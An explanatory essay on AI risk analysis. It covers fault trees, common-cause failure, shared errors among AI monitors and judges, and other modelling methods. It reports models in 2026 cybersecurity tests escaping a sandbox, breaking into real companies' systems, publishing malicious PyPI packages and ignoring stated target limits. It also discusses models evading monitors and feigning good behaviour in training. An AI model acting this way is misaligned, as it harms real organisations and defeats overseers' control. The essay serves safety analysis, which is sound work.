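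Using two numbers also causes problems, especially when analysts combine experts' answers. Suppose two independent experts give 15 and 20 per cent for a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility, and another gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn admits that the rules can produce strange results and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. Using two numbers instead of one is also still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable", in Lohn's words.

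In a fault tree, though, the pair is easy to use as long as the inputs are independent and each comes from a single source. The analyst runs the calculation twice, once with every belief and once with every plausibility. In the hospital tree, the safeguards fail together with probability 0.01495, and we can suppose that the administrators have good evidence for that. The uncertain inputs are A, the model errs, and B, the model obeys planted text. Suppose the evidence supports a belief of only 0.001 for A and 0.01 for B, but cannot rule out 0.2 and 0.5:

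Belief: (1 − 0.999 × 0.99) × 0.01495 = 0.00016
Plausibility: (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) × 0.01495 = 0.0090

| What the analyst knows about the model | Belief that the records are lost | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities, as before | 0.00103 | 0.00103 |
| Weak evidence | 0.00016 | 0.0090 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.015 |

The last row is the most useful because it covers an analyst who knows nothing about the model. Even if the model were certain to issue a destructive command, the plausibility of losing the records would be only 1.5 per cent, because the safeguards would still have to fail. If a hospital group can accept that figure, it does not need to know how the model behaves. Otherwise, it can strengthen the credentials, the rules and the backups, all of which it can inspect. The figure holds only if the safeguards fail no more often when the model misbehaves than at other times.

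But if one input to an OR gate has a plausibility of 1, so does the event above it, no matter how much the analyst knows about the other inputs. A tree with "AI catastrophe" at the top has an OR gate directly underneath, so one branch that nobody understands is enough to give the top event a plausibility of 1.

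## What if several safeguards fail for the same reason?

The probability of a minimal cut set is the product of the probabilities of its individual failures only if those failures are independent. If three safeguards each fail independently with probability 0.05, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. If whatever defeats the first safeguard always defeats the other two as well, the chance is 0.05, which is 400 times higher.

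When several safeguards or components fail for one shared reason, engineers call it common-cause failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues give examples from aerospace, such as check valves installed backwards and not tested afterwards, or turbo pumps all made from a material that was too weak. An analyst who knows the shared cause can draw it in the tree as a separate event, like the over-broad credentials that appear twice in the hospital tree, and can use a common-cause model to account for shared causes that the tree leaves out.

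### The beta-factor model

The most common of these models divides each component's failures into two kinds. A fraction of them, called beta (β), strikes all the components together, and the rest strike one component at a time. If n safeguards each fail with probability p, then:

P(all fail) ≈ ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ + β × p

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and each safeguard fails independently with probability 0.045. The probability that two safeguards both fail is therefore 0.045² + 0.005 = 0.0070, and the probability that three all fail is 0.045³ + 0.005 = 0.0051.

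| Safeguards | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0070 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.00062 | 0.0051 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.00051 | 0.0050 | 0.015 |

If the safeguards are independent, adding a third lowers the risk by 95 per cent. With a β of 0.1, it lowers the risk by only 27 per cent, and a fourth makes almost no difference because the risk can't fall below β × p. With two safeguards in place, halving β reduces the risk to 0.0048, which is lower than adding a third safeguard would make it.

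In the fault tree, the common cause becomes a basic event under an OR gate, next to the AND gate for the separate failures. The tree then has a single-event cut set as well as the original cut set of three events. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three parts that each fail once in 1,000 times. If 1 per cent of the failures have a common cause, the chance of losing all three rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They recommend adding a common-cause event wherever a design relies on several identical active parts, such as pumps or motor-operated valves.

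Nuclear analysts use records to estimate the fraction of failures that share a cause. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a database that the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory keep for American plants. Two analysts review each event, a risk specialist checks the results for consistency, and outside experts then review them. The analysts still have to judge how badly each part was damaged and whether the failures had one cause.

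They must also adapt records from one plant to another. If a fault disabled both pumps at a plant with two, someone has to decide how many it would have disabled at a plant with four. In 2003 the database's analysts reduced the maximum value of the factor they use for this from 0.85 to 0.50, because they had found the old maximum much too cautious. The estimate depends partly on judgement, even with decades of data.

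### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical pumps share their design faults, but programs for the same job can be written differently. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The method's promise of very high reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

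Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a 28th version, which had already been through several million tests.

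The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in a million. But on 1,255 tests at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as independence would allow. The gap is much wider for three versions, as calculations from the published counts show:

| | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on which at least two of the 27 versions failed | 127 | 1,255 |
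| Tests on which at least three failed | 0.5 | 704 |
| Joint failures of an average pair, per million tests | 0.36 | 13 |
| Joint failures of an average trio, per million tests | 0.00016 | 1.1 |

For an average trio, multiplying the three failure rates gives a result about 7,000 times too low. The beta-factor model gives a result that is too high. When one version failed, any other given version also failed about 2 per cent of the time, which suggests a beta of 0.02. Because the model assumes that a common cause affects every component, it predicts that a trio will fail together about as often as a pair, 13 times in a million. The average trio failed together only 1.1 times in a million, because many shared mistakes affected two versions but not the third. More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model that the NRC uses, distinguish between causes that disable two components and causes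 that disable more.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same error. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

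Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and some of his former students objected. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes the critics calling the programming process "casual" and arguing that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the tests began. They pointed to a UCLA study of six versions, which found only one pair of identical faults among 82 before the programs were accepted.

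Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also thought its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions could hardly differ. A NASA team that included one of the critics then examined 20 versions, written by a method similar to UCLA's, and also rejected independence (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). That result makes the critics' complaint about method hard to sustain, though all these programs were small and students wrote the 27 in the original experiment.

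Neither experiment showed that extra versions are useless. In the first, a vote among three versions failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. That is an 18-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the independence assumption for very reliable systems either. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence implies one joint failure in ten billion runs. Showing that the joint rate is that low would take about 30 billion runs without a joint failure. Anyone who can run that many tests can measure the combined system's failure rate directly and doesn't need to assume independence.

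### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Writing extra versions of a program used to be expensive, but language models have made code cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program. Developers also use language models to grade, filter and monitor other models' output. Both practices work best if the models make different mistakes.

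*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These percentages only cover cases where both models are wrong, so a fault tree also needs the probability of that happening.

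*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no such questions, even if every model had been wrong 70 per cent of the time. Some of the 160 may have been too hard for any model of the time, but a shared limit on ability is also a common cause of these failures.

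A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues works like an AND gate with 20 inputs. Each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, the probability that all 20 would reject a given applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of these rejections were presumably correct, because the applicant was a poor match for the job.

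In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI models agree, correcting for the fact that two accurate models often agree because both are right. Their measure is 0 if two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they agree completely. Across 130 models, agreement on this measure rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

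The researchers also asked models to grade each other. A large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. In general, judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This is a bad property in a monitor, which is meant to catch another model's mistakes.

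A follow-up from November 2026 measured joint errors directly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept the same false statement. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each fail with probability 0.05, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures gives a 0.0073 probability that both fail, almost the same as a beta of 0.1 gives. Correlation can therefore stand in for beta when two safeguards are equally reliable and seldom fail.

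The researchers tested 15 models from five families. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activations, the correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9 per cent, than for same-family pairs, at 9.8 per cent. With another way of reading the activations, the share was higher for mixed pairs, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4. Mixing families made little difference partly because the models were wrong so often that about half of their joint errors would have occurred by chance.

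Shared causes matter more for safeguards that seldom fail. If two safeguards each fail with probability 0.05, lowering the correlation between their failures from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the probability that both fail by a quarter, from 0.020 to 0.015. Even 0.015 is six times the probability if the failures were independent. Larger panels seem to have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

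All these studies measured ordinary errors, mostly on questions with known answers. They show that different models share blind spots, which is a good reason not to assume independence, but they do not measure how often two monitors would both miss a catastrophic action. Suppose two monitors each miss 10,000 of a million actions and 2,600 of the misses coincide, a correlation of about 0.25. If one of the million actions is catastrophic, the correlation would be practically the same whether or not both monitors missed it. Correlations could also be higher in real use than on a benchmark, because an attacker, or a model trying to evade its monitors, would look for actions that all of them miss.

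### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Without data on catastrophic failures, an analyst can still ask which conditions would defeat several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, did this for seven techniques meant to make AI behave safely and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. They first calculate that ten independent techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failure, would all fail together only once in ten billion times, making them far safer than a single technique with a 0.01 probability of failure. With a beta of only 0.1, however, all ten would fail together with probability 0.01, making them no safer than the single technique.

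By their analysis, five of the seven conditions threaten reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use routinely:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to feign good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
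- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

All five also threaten two related techniques. One replaces the human judgements with an AI's, and the other, weak-to-strong training, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Representation engineering differs more from these, because it alters the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. Counting the conditions that threaten every technique in a combination gives a rough list of its single points of failure:

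| Techniques used together | Conditions that threaten all of them |
|---|---|
| Human feedback alone | 5 |
| Human feedback and AI feedback | 5 |
| Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training | 5 |
| Human feedback and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |

Going from one technique to three removes none of the five conditions, while adding a single technique of a different kind removes three. The condition that remains in the last row is that good behaviour fails to carry over to new situations. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI avoids it. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, and Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They also knew of no leading model trained by debate, so the best pair in the table may not be available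 in practice.

Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument, not by experiment, and call them exploratory. In their table, they mark iterated amplification, in which people break tasks into parts for weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but in their text they describe it as potentially prone to both. A listed condition means only that a technique has a real chance of failing, so the counts cannot be turned into a beta. They are more useful for deciding which technique to add next.

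### Making safeguards fail separately

The simplest way to lower beta is to choose safeguards that work differently. Suppose a company has one monitor that fails with probability 0.05 and wants a second safeguard. Adding another monitor of the same kind, with a beta of 0.1, would reduce the probability that both fail to 0.0070. Adding an unrelated safeguard that fails twice as often would reduce it to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0050. The unrelated safeguard is the better choice as long as it fails less than 14 per cent of the time. Dung and Mai advise researchers to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even if those techniques are less reliable.

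The safeguards least likely to fail along with an AI agent are probably those that do not use a language model. A planted instruction that fools an agent may also fool a monitor that reads the same document, but it has no effect on a backup stored offline. Two monitors from different companies are less different than they seem if they learned from much the same text. Even methods that look different can work in a similar way. Goel and colleagues mention research on "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and to complement training it to refuse requests. The two methods turned out to have similar effects.

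The 27 programs showed that separate development does not guarantee different mistakes. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers deliberately look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them. A designer of AI safeguards could begin by listing what the safeguards share, such as the underlying model, the training data, the definition of a dangerous action and the administrator who sets them up. Each item can then become an event in the fault tree.

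Shared errors are hard to notice in use because two models that agree appear to confirm each other. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about one of them. The check misses cases in which both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

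Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events. In the 2026 bow-tie diagram, accounting for dependence could increase the risk by as much as a factor of three. Neither Dung and Mai nor the studies of shared model errors estimate a beta for a set of AI safeguards. Without an estimate, an analyst can at least repeat the calculation for several values of beta, as in the first table above, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

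A developer could estimate beta by running the same attacks against several safeguards and counting the joint failures. Suppose testers try 10,000 attacks on two monitors, each monitor misses 500, and 70 get past both. If the monitors failed independently, we would expect only 25 to get past both, and 70 corresponds to a beta of about 0.1. That estimate applies to an attacker who picks attacks at random from the test set. An attacker who discovered any of the 70 could keep using it to get past both monitors.

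## What does a fault tree leave out, and do other methods capture it?

A beta factor corrects a fault tree's calculations for shared causes, but the tree still treats each event as either occurring or not, its gates don't account for when events occur, and it includes only events the analyst thought of. Critics object to all of these limitations, and several other methods are meant to address them.

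### Partial failures and the order of events

Many safeguards can partly fail. Suppose the hospital group accepts any alarm that sounds within 15 minutes and any administrator who responds within 30. One night the alarm takes 14 minutes and the administrator takes another 28, but the agent needs only 40 minutes to delete all the records. The records are lost even though both safeguards met their standards.

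The analyst can fix this example by redefining the event as "alarm and response together take more than 40 minutes", or by giving each safeguard several levels, such as fast, slow and absent. Ten safeguards with three levels each have 59,049 joint states, compared with 1,024 if each either works or fails. The objection is therefore mostly about the extra work, which grows quickly when many safeguards vary by degree.

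An ordinary AND gate also doesn't account for the order in which events happen. Suppose the hospital's backup breaks in October. If the agent deleted the records in March, staff have already restored them and the broken backup does no harm, but if the agent deletes them after the backup breaks, they are lost. The hospital tree avoided this problem by assuming that each weakness is present all year or not at all.

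Dugan and colleagues invented dynamic fault trees in the early 1990s to handle such cases, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of diagrams used in security. The best-known new gate is the priority-AND gate, whose output occurs only if all its inputs occur in a fixed order:

```
Records lost
└─ PRIORITY-AND (in this order)
   ├─ 1. The backup breaks, and nobody repairs it
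   └─ 2. The agent deletes the records
```

Suppose each event independently has a 10 per cent chance of happening during the year, at a random time. An AND gate gives the probability that both happen as 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The backup breaks first in half of those cases, so a priority-AND gate gives 0.005. If three events had to happen in one particular order, the probability would be a sixth of the AND gate's figure. An analyst who ignores order therefore overestimates the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

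Other dynamic gates describe components that depend on each other. A spare gate can represent a backup that stays switched off until the main component fails. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) explains that ordinary trees cannot model such spares faithfully, and that future cars will need these spares to keep driving safely after a fault. A functional dependency gate disables several components once a trigger event occurs.

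Analysts usually calculate dynamic trees with Markov models, which list every state of the system and the rates at which it moves between them. These models require failure rates over time, and even a single yearly probability is hard to obtain for an AI model. But it can still be worth showing the order of events in the tree. A company that discovers a model's bad goals before giving it control of the company's servers is in a much better position than one that discovers them afterwards.

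### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the study of 27 programs, objects that accidents in complex systems often happen even though every component works as specified, because the components interact in unsafe ways. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore looks for inadequate control instead of broken parts. The analyst draws the system as nested control loops, in which controllers give commands and receive feedback, and asks when it would be unsafe to give each command, to omit it, or to give it too early or too late. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a language model, its automated checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, the human override comes too late, and a malicious user obtains instructions for making a new pathogen.

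Fault trees can include such events, since the 1981 handbook counts its mistimed drawbridge as a fault. An analyst could likewise put the checker's approval and the late override under an AND gate. But an analyst who asks only what broke may never think of them. STPA provides a systematic way to find them but does not produce probabilities, so the two methods can work together.

This objection is particularly relevant to AI because a model can do harm by performing well. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) distinguish hazards of incompetence, in which a system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, in which it succeeds at something they do not want. Measures such as accuracy detect hazards of incompetence much more readily, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards of competence to cause more harm.

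### Opponents who choose their route

Strengthening one valve does not make another valve more likely to fail, but strengthening one safeguard may send an attacker to another. Suppose attackers can reach a company's model by two routes. Attempts on route 1 succeed 10 per cent of the time and attempts on route 2 succeed 5 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of attackers choose route 1:

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09

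The company then lowers the success rate on route 1 to 1 per cent. If the attackers' habits stay the same, the overall rate falls to 0.018, a reduction of 80 per cent. If all the attackers move to route 2, it falls only to 0.05, a reduction of 44 per cent. The analyst could therefore overestimate the benefit even with perfect measurements of both safeguards.

One reply is to assume that the attacker always takes the best route. The analyst then uses the highest success rate instead of the average, so the figure falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The minimal cut sets also stay valid, because they show which combinations of failures let an attacker in, whichever one the attacker prefers.

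That figure is for a single attempt. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance, has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Touzet and colleagues point out that real attempts are not independent, because someone whose first 100 phishing messages fail will improve the next one.

Jackson and colleagues found that most current models of AI risk show one likely attack against fixed defences. Real attacks may last weeks while both sides change tactics. Analysts could divide the model into time steps or simulate attackers and defenders as separate agents, but either approach requires many more estimates. They could also keep the model simple and replace it often, though workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

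A capable AI model raises the same problem even without a human attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The model might also find a route that nobody included in the tree.

### Causes nobody wrote down

A fault tree gives the same result whether a cause does not exist or the analyst overlooked it. Better data on the listed events will not reveal the omission, and neither will a Monte Carlo simulation, which samples only from the listed inputs. The simulation's uncertainty interval therefore does not account for missing causes, which may be the largest source of uncertainty.

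Completeness is harder to achieve for AI than for a reactor because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Jackson and colleagues report that nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts can work from established lists of attack methods.

Workshop participants concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. This limits how a regulator can use the result. Suppose the legal limit for some disaster is one in 10,000 per year. If a sound tree gives one in 1,000, the regulator can refuse permission, because any missing causes would only add to the risk. But if the tree gives one in 100,000, the regulator cannot safely approve the system, because a missing cause could be ten times as likely as all the listed ones combined. An omission can also make the estimate too high, if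 the analyst leaves out a necessary condition under an AND gate.

The best reply is that an analyst can cover unknown causes by defining events in terms of their effects. "The agent issues a destructive command" includes every possible reason for the command. The hospital tree could omit some of those reasons only once it divided the event into a model error and planted text. If the group could measure the rate of destructive commands directly, it would not need a complete list of reasons. Safeguards can also cover unknown causes. For example, an offline backup helps regardless of why the agent deleted the records.

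But someone has to know which effect to measure and where a safeguard is needed. Wisakanto and colleagues separate "unknown unknowns", which nobody has foreseen or understands, from "unknown knowns", which people understand but have overlooked. More careful work can uncover the overlooked risks. For unforeseen risks, they recommend adaptive methods and an ample safety margin.

### The 2026 evaluation incidents

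A series of accidents in 2026 shows how much an analyst might have listed in advance. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

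The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and got into the database of a customer-facing system. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

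If the top event is that a model under test gains unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, the reports suggest a cut set of roughly six events:

| Event | Could an analyst have listed it? |
|---|---|
| The test network has an open path to the internet | Yes |
| Nobody checks the path or stops the run in time | Yes |
| The instructions set no limits on targets | Yes |
| The usual safeguards are off | Yes, because testers chose this |
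| A reachable system has weak defences | Yes, because this is almost certain |
| The model attacks despite signs that the system is real | In outline, but not with a reliable probability |

Foreseeing the first five events requires no special insight into AI. They are closer to Wisakanto and colleagues' unknown knowns than to events nobody could have imagined. Yet neither Anthropic nor its testing partner noticed the open connection until July. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk because nothing in it is real. People who see no danger in a test have little reason to draw a fault tree for it, so the main omission may have been the top event.

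The model's behaviour was harder to foresee. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in earlier models, but had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted area. When it later built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. An analyst could have written down the event beforehand but might easily have given it a probability of 1 per cent.

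The simulated version also casts doubt on one row of the table. In July, Anthropic thought that clear limits on targets would probably have prevented the incidents. The later test stated such limits, but Mythos 5 often ignored them. For that model, the missing limits may not have been necessary, and if so they do not belong in the minimal cut set.

Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. This mistaken argument accompanied the attack and also disabled a safeguard against it, a common-cause failure that would have been especially hard to anticipate. When Anthropic tested whether a monitor would have caught the model, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions if it could read the reasoning and about 50 per cent if it could not.

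The misconfiguration was also only one way for a model to reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. The OpenAI models escaped on their own. A better tree would put accidental connection, deliberate connection and escape under an OR gate.

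This list is easier to write after the incidents than before them, when an analyst would have had to consider many other events that never happened. The case still suggests that asking ordinary questions about networks and permissions would have prevented more harm than trying to imagine exotic behaviour.

### Finding the cause afterwards

Fault trees can also help investigators explain an accident that has already happened. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of "actual causality" to do this. Under this theory, investigators consider whether the outcome would have been different if an event had not occurred, while allowing for the possibility that another event would have caused the same outcome anyway.

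Suppose the hospital group has lost its records. The model erred (A), the credentials were too broad (C), the permission rule was faulty (X) and the backup did not work (Y), but nobody had planted a malicious instruction (B). Two minimal cut sets have occurred, {A,C} and {A,X,Y}. Under two of the three definitions of a cause that Caltais and colleagues study, every member of a minimal cut set that has occurred is a cause, so A, C, X and Y are all causes.

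The third definition covers the smallest groups of events whose absence would have prevented the loss, which here are {A}, {C,X} and {C,Y}. An investigator who stopped at the first fault would have missed that correcting the credentials alone would not have saved the records, because the faulty rule and the broken backup would still have let the deletion succeed.

By this reasoning, the 2026 incidents can be both technical failures and failures of the model. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure, because the models treated the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. If closing the connection would have prevented an attack, and better behaviour by the model would also have prevented it, then the open connection and the model's behaviour were both causes.

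Anthropic tested some of these counterfactuals by returning to points in the recorded runs, changing what the model saw, and letting it continue. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the new text suggested that nobody had authorised the attack, so the lack of this information was probably one cause. Clearer signs that the setting was real made little difference to Mythos 5, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains less than Anthropic first thought. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, which suggests that it stopped in the original run partly by luck.

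Caltais and colleagues also found that two trees with identical cut sets can identify different causes, because their intermediate events differ. They see this as a possible advantage. If the analyst missed a cause, an intermediate event may occur even though none of its listed inputs did. Ordinary fault tree calculations don't account for that possibility.

### From gates to probability tables

A Bayesian network can include it. This is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct influences. An analyst can turn any ordinary fault tree into a Bayesian network by replacing each gate with a table. The table for an AND gate gives the output a probability of 1 when all inputs occur and 0 otherwise.

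Suppose a breach requires an open network path and a model that tries to attack outside the exercise. The last column replaces the strict AND gate with an uncertain one, using invented figures:

| Path open? | Model tries to attack outside? | Breach, AND gate | Breach, uncertain gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.02 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.01 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

The 0.9 allows for a target that resists the attack, the 0.02 for a model that escapes, and the 0.01 for causes that nobody has listed. If the path is open with probability 0.05 and the model tries to attack with probability 0.2, the AND gate gives 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The uncertain gate gives:

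0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0132

The two gates give similar totals but lead to different conclusions after a breach. With the AND gate, an investigator would be certain that the path was open. With the uncertain gate, the probability that it was open is 0.0094 ÷ 0.0132, or 71 per cent, so it is still worth looking for an escape. The network can take in other evidence, such as a network scan or a new test result, in the same way.

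Analysts can represent dependence by adding an arrow from one variable to another. Suppose an open path gives the model more opportunities, so that it tries to attack with probability 0.5 if the path is open and 0.2 if it is closed. The probability of a breach then doubles to 0.027. Analysts can also represent a shared cause as a variable with arrows to several safeguards. If they have doubts about a gate, like those in ASI-PATH, they can add a variable that represents which gate is correct.

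This flexibility requires many more numbers. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 1,024 rows unless the analyst assumes a simpler pattern. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so the analyst has to model a race in which two companies respond to each other as a series of time steps. Adding a probability of 0.01 for unlisted causes only records that the list may be incomplete, since nobody has measured that figure.

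### Three proposals for AI

PRA for AI, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to deal with completeness. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then trace paths from the system to the harm and back again.

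This procedure might well have exposed the open connection in the 2026 tests, because the list includes unintended access points and an assessor would have had to ask what the model could do with them. Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that the list is exhaustive, and they expect assessors to add hazards for each system. They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Their probability estimates are broad bands, often spanning a factor of ten.

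Murray and colleagues warn that this may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. In their method, experts estimate the factors behind the yearly damage from selected attacks, which keeps the number manageable and measures how severe the harm is. However, the method covers only the chosen scenarios, and they do not claim that it works for gradual harms such as labour market disruption.

Jackson and colleagues compare this scenario-based method with a Bayesian network from earlier work led by Jackson. The network is meant to calculate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. It includes defences as variables and can show how they depend on one another. The comparison is not independent, because people who developed each of the three proposals helped write it, but it discusses the proposals' weaknesses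 openly.

| Objection | Dynamic fault tree | STPA | PRA for AI | Scenario-based method | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures can be partial | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Order and timing matter | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | With time steps |
| Harm can occur with no broken part | If listed | Yes | Yes | For misuse | If listed |
| Opponents adapt | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | With time steps |
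| Causes may be missing | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

"Partly" in the last row means that a method helps analysts search for causes, but none of the methods can show when they have found them all. The Bayesian network handles the most objections within the calculation, but it also needs the most estimates, and workshop participants doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data are this poor.

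They favoured using several models over searching for a single best one. If models with different structures all rank one safeguard above another, that ranking deserves more confidence, even if their estimates of total damage differ. But this works only if the models are different enough. If the analysts all start from the same list of causes and that list omits an open network connection, agreement between their models is no evidence that the connection is closed.
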